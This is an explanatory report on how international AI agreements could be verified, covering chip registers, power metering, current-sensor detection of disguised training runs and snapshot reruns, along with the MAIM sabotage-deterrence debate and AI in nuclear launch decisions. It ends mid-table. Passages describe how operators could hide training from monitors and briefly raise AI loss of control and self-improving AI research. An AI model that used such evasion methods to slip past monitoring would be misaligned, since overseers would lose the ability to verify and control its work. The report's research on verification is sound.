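Inspectors could probably check a limit on large, declared AI data centres with methods much like those of nuclear arms control, because they can count or measure chips, buildings and electricity. They would find it much harder to confirm what the chips are computing, find small hidden sites or establish what a model can do. Researchers have proposed many technical checks since 2023, but most are still designs or small experiments. One of the most detailed tests, from November 2026, covered a single chip.

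### What a treaty would count

New START inspectors counted the warheads on missiles. AI has no such obvious unit, so negotiators would have to choose what to limit.

| Object of the limit | What an inspector could observe | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial numbers, sales records, the chips in a building | Chips that never entered the register |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | Small sites, or the purpose of a large one |
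| Training runs | Electricity use, network traffic, records of the work | Training declared as something else |
| What models can do | Results of tests on the models presented | A stronger model, or an ability the tests miss |

Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles but, as Hatz points out, they are not radioactive. Hidden chips are therefore harder to detect than hidden uranium, which can leave particles that inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

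*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but linked only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, to particular sites. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and the power to demand company records could locate more chips.

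Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding infrared images and suppliers' records. It also proposes checking the design of declared buildings for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

A limit on what models can do would address the danger most directly, since the other three limits are only stand-ins for it. But testers can examine only the models they are given, and a good result does not rule out an ability nobody thought to test for. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which independent experts can check against objective standards. Methods for looking inside a neural network do not yet give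 evidence that all AI experts would accept.

Several proposals would limit training runs, usually by capping the total number of arithmetic operations. An inspector can estimate that number from the chips and electricity used, but cannot observe it directly.

### What worked in the nuclear case

The most thorough comparison of nuclear and AI verification is by Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker reviewed three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and those banning nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system that came into wide use had no known major failure. These methods did most of the work:

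- **Detailed declarations.** Each government had to report what it had and where. Even a false report can help inspectors, because a liar has to keep many details consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a mineral called barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents said it was for filtering acid.
- **Simple measurements on site.** Inspectors mostly counted, weighed and used tape measures, and kept more sensitive instruments for smaller samples.
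- **Watching the exits.** For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, describes.
- **Remote sensors.** A network planned to have 300 stations listens for nuclear explosions and samples the air. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests.
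- **Access to undeclared sites.** Intelligence agencies tipped off the IAEA about suspicious places, and the Additional Protocol gave inspectors the right to visit them.

IAEA safeguards without an Additional Protocol, a weaker form of verification, failed to detect secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The negotiators of the 1970s had assumed that intelligence agencies would find such sites, and that most countries could not build them anyway.

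Few governments are known to have tried to cheat the strongest verification systems, so their clean record is limited evidence that they work. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. The record also covers only periods when inspectors had access. Since Baker wrote, Iran has shut inspectors out of its main sites and New START has expired, so even a system that reliably catches cheating can end when one government stops cooperating.

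### Baker's case for AI

Baker makes a fairly narrow claim about AI. It concerns rules on training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, and checks built into the chips themselves, such as a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Baker expects three main objections and compares each with a nuclear system that overcame a similar or greater difficulty:

- **Secrecy.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre.
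- **Cost.** The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for verification in 2022. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting large AI data centres would cost about the same or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers relied on satellites for years before they accepted inspectors.

The argument depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. It also depends on governments setting up a modest inspection system early, with powers they can widen later. That flexibility matters because the IAEA adopted some improvements quickly by majority vote, while those that each country had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

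Baker calls these preparations "tall orders", and most of the difficulty lies in them. The study shows that governments have tolerated intrusive inspections before, but not that anyone can build the checks needed for AI. More than three years later, engineers have made some progress on the first preparation, but there is still no international system for inspecting AI chips.

### Telling permitted AI from banned AI

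Inspectors also need a rule that they can apply to what they see. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, takes this lesson from the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In Hickey's account, the treaty was possible because both governments thought such missiles were destabilising and were confident that they could identify each other's. Hickey calls this second condition "distinguishability".

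Verifying limits took some ingenuity even for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. The two carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector.

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rates how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military AI at each stage of development:

| Part of the system | Distinguishability |
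|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low |
| Training data | Low |
| Compute | Low to medium |
| Software built around the model | Medium |
| Military hardware that uses the model | High |

The ratings are low at the top because the same chips, data and methods serve both civilian and military purposes. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help army medics decide whom to treat first, and developers can adapt a finished model to a new task cheaply. The problem gets worse as models become more general. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to use the Aegis missile defence system because Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not Russia's long-range ones. A general-purpose model has no visible limit of this kind that would reassure a rival.

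Hickey therefore prefers to restrict the weapons that use AI, which inspectors can see, and to set "red lines" around a few dangerous abilities, such as self-replication. Scharre and Lamberth likewise suggest, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that rules could cover the size, weight or payload of military systems that use AI. But such rules would do little about a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre. An inspector would also struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner can easily change the software.

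Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" for the models themselves. The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Under the digital version, governments would test each other's models, probably starting among allies. This could work for public models, which anyone can already test, but governments would have much more reason to withhold unreleased and military ones.

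The INF Treaty also suggests a way to avoid part of Hickey's problem. When the superpowers negotiated it, they could tell a missile's range but could not check whether it carried a nuclear warhead, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The treaty banned both nuclear and conventional missiles in the same range. An AI treaty could similarly limit all training runs above a certain size, civilian or military, so that inspectors would not have to judge their purpose. Such a limit would also stop harmless and useful projects.

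The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which gave it an advantage in verification that limits on AI would lack. Perry World House explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that a total ban is much easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single missile proves a violation. Nobody proposes to ban every AI chip, so finding one would not show that a limit had been broken.

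### A worked example: a 10-megawatt data centre

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a country declares a data centre that uses 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate this with about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, at 1 kilowatt per chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

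| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 kW ÷ 1 kW | 10,000 |
| Top speed of the site | 10,000 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ operations a second |
| Maximum in 90 days | 10¹⁹ × 7.8 million | 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Total at 40% of top speed | 0.4 × 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Shortest time to reach the limit | 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ | 10 million seconds, or 116 days |
| Time at 40% of top speed | 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁹) | 25 million seconds, or 289 days |

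Large training runs never reach the chips' top speed, and 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Even at top speed, the site would need at least 116 days to break the limit alone. If inspectors visited every three months and could tell whether a large run was under way, they would have time to raise the alarm. The IAEA times its plutonium inspections in a similar way.

The inspectors need both the power figure and the chip count. If the owner installed newer chips that did three times as much work per kilowatt, the same 10 megawatts would support three times as many operations. Using a less precise number format can also roughly double an H100's speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that data centres are harder to assess when they combine old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

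A power meter also shows roughly how hard the chips worked. If the site averaged 6 megawatts over the 90 days, it probably did about 60 per cent of the possible work, or 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. This is an estimate, because idle chips also use electricity and some settings get more computing from the same amount of power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows.

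The uncertainty matters more at large sites. If inspectors can account for all but 5 per cent of a site's capacity, the remainder at the 10-megawatt site could perform at most 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a twenty-fifth of the limit. At a 1,000-megawatt site, it could perform up to 3.9 × 10²⁶, nearly four times the limit. Inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

Even perfect meters would not show whether a site's chips were training one model, training a hundred small ones or answering customers' questions. They also would not show whether the site was doing part of a larger run shared with other sites, what a model had learned, or what was happening at undeclared sites.

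### Checking what the chips are doing

To fill some of these gaps, inspectors would need evidence about the work itself, which they could get, for example, by repeating part of it. The operator saves snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors pick some at random, rerun the steps between them and compare the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes reruns of this kind. Inspectors would not need to do many. If 5 per cent of the recorded steps were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

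Even when an operator reports its work honestly, a rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because small differences in software and hardware change the arithmetic. A mismatch therefore "proves nothing", according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). *OVIG* (2026) offers a method that accepts harmless variation up to a measured boundary. Reruns also check only the reported work, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

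Mathematical proofs could give stronger assurance. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies computational overhead as the main obstacle. Secure areas built into chips are much faster, but both sides have to trust the manufacturer. That would be awkward for the United States and China, since each would have to rely partly on the other's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that proofs of training still need research, and found no prototype of a system for several countries to jointly authorise a training run.

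Monitoring devices outside the chips avoid some of the trust problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a box that records the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so both sides can check it later. The draft treaty would also let inspectors restrict how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast connections more than ordinary use does.

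Research on electrical sensors is further along. Training and ordinary use draw current in different patterns, and in two earlier studies from 2026 sensors distinguished them with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, though both methods did worse against some kinds of disguised training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia chip while it did permitted work, then had a program flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching the program to recognise training.

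The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are good results for a first test, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method also relies on complete and honest recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that faulty recordings can stop the monitor from raising an alarm when it should, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with known training. Experts who verify nuclear warheads by comparing them with a reference warhead have a similar problem, because they must first show that the reference is genuine.

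Inspectors would also receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour if each of the 10,000 chips in the worked example had its own sensor and each sensor raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours. They could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tested this on a real cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the electricity use of a whole data centre, but it uses simulated data.

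An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Kimpson compares it with an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

### Inspection and secrecy

Data centres hold very valuable secrets, including model weights and training methods, and some are also used for military work, so a government may reasonably fear that a foreign inspector is a spy. This problem is worse for some technologies than for others, according to a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cited in an article in War on the Rocks. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the facility, where there may be commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

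An AI data centre is more like the fermenter. The comparison is discouraging because the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, though secrecy is only one reason for this. AMC Insights (2026) gives that treaty 18.82 on its scale of verification strength, against 56.84 for New START. It attributes such unusually low scores more to the politics of the negotiations than to how dangerous the weapons are.

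Baker replies that careful procedures made the risk to nuclear secrets manageable. Escorts accompanied inspectors, hosts checked their equipment, and some IAEA cameras stored their pictures instead of sending them abroad. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the SALT talks because it feared espionage, but accepted them in 1987. Current sensors also limit what inspectors learn, since they never read the data on a chip. But a sensor that can recognise different kinds of work may also reveal something about that work, so the chip's owner would want limits on what it records.

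The checks that best protect secrets also verify the least. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers guarded gates around data centres, like those at Votkinsk, highly feasible within two years. Guards could confirm that chips had not left, but not what the chips were being used for. If the parties cannot agree on a more revealing check, they can switch the chips off and verify that they stay off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort. This exposes almost nothing, but the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment.

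Governments could also sign a treaty without any checks. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026). Such a treaty may be enough when nobody gains much by cheating, but it would be weak between rivals who each think the other could secretly gain a decisive lead.

### When the limit goes out of date

More efficient training methods could make a fixed limit obsolete. If they halved the compute needed for a dangerous model every six months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ in three years. The 10-megawatt site could then train it in less than five days instead of 289. A site with about 160 chips could train it in 289 days using about 0.16 megawatts, far below the size that satellites reliably detect.

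The rate is uncertain, but the direction is clear. Baker proposes to keep lowering the threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk training. The treaty would need to let a technical body do this without requiring every country to ratify the change.

A lower threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known chips would still work, though at greater expense, because inspectors watch each chip individually. Tracking new chips from the factory would also remain feasible. The search for hidden sites would fail first, since small data centres look like ordinary buildings and inspectors would have far more places to search.

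This is a good reason to register chips early, even if the first limit is so high that it affects almost nobody. Inspectors will not have to search later for chips they have tracked from the factory. The register would not help if people could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that this would undermine checks based on AI chips, whatever the threshold.

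## Nuclear deterrence and the idea of deterring a rival's AI project

During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither had a good reason to attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a somewhat similar standoff for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Governments would sabotage any rival project that was about to give one country dominance, and the threat would discourage anyone from starting one. But nuclear deterrence allows a government to wait until it is sure of an attack, while the AI version requires it to act first, probably on incomplete evidence. The threat of sabotage could slow a race between the United States and China, but it is unlikely to keep the peace for long unless the two countries also agree on inspections.

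### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction is a situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other, whichever strikes first. It depends on the following steps:

1. Each country keeps some weapons where an attacker cannot find or destroy them all, such as on submarines at sea, on mobile launchers and in hardened silos.
2. The surviving weapons are enough to devastate the attacker, and someone is able and willing to order their use.
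3. The other country knows this, so it expects any attack to end in its own destruction.

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads in silos and 500 on submarines at sea. A surprise attack that destroys 95 per cent of the warheads in silos but finds none of the submarines leaves 550 warheads. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought it was enough to be able to retaliate by killing about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, which takes far fewer than 1,500 warheads.

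This gave both sides a reason to accept limits. Extra warheads added little once retaliation was certain, so a country could agree to a ceiling without becoming less safe. Missile defences were more worrying because a country that could shoot down most of the 550 surviving warheads might think it could win a war. In 1972 the two superpowers therefore limited their missile defences as well as their missiles, agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other.

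In practice they never fully accepted the situation. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that both sides toyed with weapons suited to a first strike and with plans for fighting a nuclear war. But he thinks senior leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

### The false alarm of September 1983

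Guaranteed retaliation is dangerous if a government can retaliate by mistake. American computers wrongly reported Soviet attacks in 1979, when someone loaded a training exercise into the warning system, and in 1980, when a chip failed. In 1995 Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile.

The best-known false alarm happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. US-Soviet relations were terrible, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight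 reflected off clouds had set off the alarm.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But stability that night rested partly on one officer's willingness to doubt the equipment. Doubting an alarm is easier if the country can still retaliate after the first explosions. The Soviet Union kept most of its strategic warheads on land, many in silos at known locations, so its leaders had more reason than the Americans to fear losing their weapons if they waited.

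### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government cannot ignore a rival that is close to building superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps overcome nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Either way, other governments would have a strong reason to disable the project. Because every government would know this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

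The sabotage would start small and become more severe if the rival carried on:

1. Spies find out what the rival is doing.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage a training run.
3. Hackers openly attack the rival's data centres.
4. Armed forces destroy data centres or their power supply.
5. The attacks spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, adds grimmer possibilities in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. These include murdering AI researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country. Delaney considers these much less likely than cyberattacks.

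*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures that would make the standoff safer. Rivals would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond to them. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that others took it as preparation for a race, and they would gradually let each other inspect data centres. The original proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Deliberately staying open to attack is the same idea as the 1972 limits on missile defences.

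Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can verify that their rivals are showing restraint. They do not expect it to last for decades, as nuclear deterrence has.

### When restraint is the best choice

A simple model shows what the threat of sabotage would have to achieve. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace people in most economic and military tasks, receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating one that races. If either country races, the added risk of accidents, misuse and war reduces both countries' payoffs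 by *c*.

Take *A* = 110, *B* = 10, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 10. If both countries wait, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect 60. If only one races, it can expect 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 10 − 10 = 80, and the other can expect 20. If both race, each can expect 50.

Abraham's model does not include sabotage. The table adds it as a third policy, in which a country waits but attacks its rival's project if the rival races. The illustrative numbers assume that nine attacks in ten succeed and return both countries to 60, while a failed attack leaves the racer with 80 and the attacker with 20. Any attack also lowers both payoffs by 5. The row country's payoff is listed first.

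| | Rival waits | Rival races | Rival waits but will sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 | 60, 60 |
| **Race** | 80, 20 | 50, 50 | 57, 51 |
| **Wait but sabotage a racer** | 60, 60 | 51, 57 | 60, 60 |

Without sabotage, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 60 if the rival waits, and 50 instead of 20 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 50, although they would get 60 if both waited. The threat of sabotage changes this, because a country that races under that threat can expect only 57, less than the 60 from both waiting. The threat is believable because a country gets 51 by attacking a racing rival and 50 by joining the race.

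The result depends on sabotage usually succeeding, the loss from an attack being small, and the other country detecting most races. If only half of the attacks succeed, the racer's expected payoff is 65 and the attacker's is 35, so racing is the better choice and the threat does not deter it. If the risk of war raises the loss from an attack from 5 to 20, the racer's payoff falls to 42, which should deter it. But the attacker's payoff falls to 36, and it would do better to race as well, so the rival may not believe the threat. Racing is also the better choice if the other country fails to notice more than about 13 per cent of races.

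In Abraham's model, restraint can work without sabotage if the shared harm, *c*, is large enough that (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*. The left side is 30 in this example, so a shared harm of 40 would be enough. Racing against a careful rival would then bring 50 instead of 60. Each country would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need some way to reassure each other.

Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In a multi-round version of the model, Abraham and colleagues include the profits countries make from AI before AGI arrives. With the same numbers and fixed policies, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds only if careful development earns at least 2.2 points a round more than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn at least 20 points a round more.

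A newer model is more pessimistic about sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

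All these numbers are invented, and real governments would act on their own guesses about them. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a series of RAND exercises about an AGI crisis, participants who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leading country. Games are weak evidence about how real governments would act, but these results suggest that a mistaken belief in a large advantage could be as dangerous as a real advantage.

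### Noticing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would misjudge a rival's AI project in two ways. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than competing American models.

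Besides watching data centres, which is feasible for the large ones, governments would therefore also have to follow research at a dozen or more American laboratories and at Chinese companies with close ties to the state. The spying could itself cause trouble, because a spy checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets. If each side feared that the other was about to attack, both would be under pressure to attack first.

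Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They are right that governments would consider sabotage anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to attack will find it harder to hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

They also expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, finds this circular. Abecassis explains in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a government needs good information before it can threaten a specific project, which it would get only from the inspections. It could threaten something else instead, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that is closer to blackmail and carries a greater risk of war.

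### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks suggests the trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond, and that companies are automating research gradually. A country could approach that trigger in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

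Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in which the recursion takes months or years. They also point out that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the US power grid. Delaney's example is that Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down a Russian aircraft near its territory, but is more careful than it would be if NATO never did.

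These examples involve events that both sides would notice, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. But a company that went from automating 80 per cent of its research to 95 per cent might look no different from outside. Some vagueness is probably tolerable in a threat against AI projects, but the two governments would have to talk regularly about what they were seeing, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

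MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A line there would be easier to monitor, but it would stop a lot of useful AI, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might only cause delays, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one from before the damage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian enrichment machines, probably destroyed only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In simulations that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other and slowed each other down, but both kept developing AI.

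Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects are unusually exposed today. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a few companies supply the essential hardware. Protecting all this would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on research. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, since it shows how seriously the country behind it takes the danger.

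This may be true for now, but it gives both countries a reason to become less vulnerable. If AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, they could be threatened only with missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

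Delaney tries to quantify the argument with three probabilities, all personal judgements, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By Delaney's own definitions, however, such a delay needs only the first two steps, which gives 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

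### Attacking before the harm

Mazarr argues that the proposal "inverts" the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

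Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. They say their argument rests on the features of AI and does not need to meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence. In their view, a country can be discouraged from starting another project without knowing who sabotaged its last one. They answer the charge that sabotage is coercive by arguing that seeking total dominance is the real aggression and that stopping it is self-defence.

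The moral point is arguable, but it does not solve the problem of timing. In 1983 the Soviet Union could wait for proof, because it would still have had some weapons to retaliate with. A government that waits for proof of superintelligence may no longer be able to do anything about it. Mazarr adds that the threat of attack might encourage a country to hurry, because it could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence quickly enough.

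Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring. After the strikes of June 2025, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has about 620. Against China, the higher steps of the escalation ladder would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power, which no other nuclear power has done on a large scale.

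### Protecting data centres instead

Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would protect itself by hiding, dispersing and fortifying its data centres and by preparing society for cyberattacks and new diseases. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

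Both camps appeal to the Cold War, but they give opposite advice about fortifying data centres. Fortifying missile silos was stabilising because it protected the ability to retaliate, while defending cities against missiles was destabilising because it could make a first strike look safe. A fortified data centre could have either effect. It might run the systems a country needs to survive an attack or train a model the country hopes to use to dominate everyone else, and a rival would have trouble telling which.

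The choice depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gains a decisive lead overnight. If that is right, resilience is clearly the safer policy. But if a company could turn a short lead into dominance within months, a promise not to interfere would be very hard to keep.

### Whether the United States and China are vulnerable in the same way

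The main limits on nuclear weapons came after both superpowers had become vulnerable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and a long-range missile in 1957, but agreed to limit strategic weapons only in 1972, when its forces were roughly equal to America's. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, see the same pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But vulnerability alone was not enough, since the world's arsenals kept growing until 1986.

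The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, and advanced AI may not change that. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force or stop every missile. The attacker could never test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

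If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, so it has less reason to risk war over a rival's data centres. But this gives neither country a reason to slow its own AI development. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders may attack because they believe their deterrent is about to fail, even if it isn't. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive shift in power. American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

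American and Chinese AI projects are not equally exposed to spying and attack. American laboratories are probably easier to spy on than Chinese ones, as Arnold notes, and the United States has far more computing capacity to lose. China publishes many of its best models, and once people have copies, an attack on a data centre cannot remove them. So there is no balance in AI like the one between the American and Soviet missile forces in 1972.

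The closest counterpart to mutual vulnerability is the danger of losing control of a superintelligent system, which would threaten both countries whoever built it. This danger is the shared cost *c* in the model, but it affects decisions only if both governments believe in it. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, so it gives no sign that they do.

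## Agreements on AI in nuclear launch decisions

Negotiations between nuclear powers about AI have mainly concerned the narrow question of whether a machine may decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Two years later they were reportedly discussing a three-way agreement with Russia, but the declaration from the Shenzhen summit does not mention AI. A government gives up very little by promising human control, nobody can check whether it keeps the promise, and the promise does not limit AI development. The promise also leaves out most of the ways AI could make nuclear war more likely.

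### From a warning to a launch order

A launch order is the last step in a process that begins with plans and sensors, and AI could be useful at every step but could also fail there.

| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, before any crisis | Suggest targets and draft strike plans | Commanders approve plans that nobody has examined properly |
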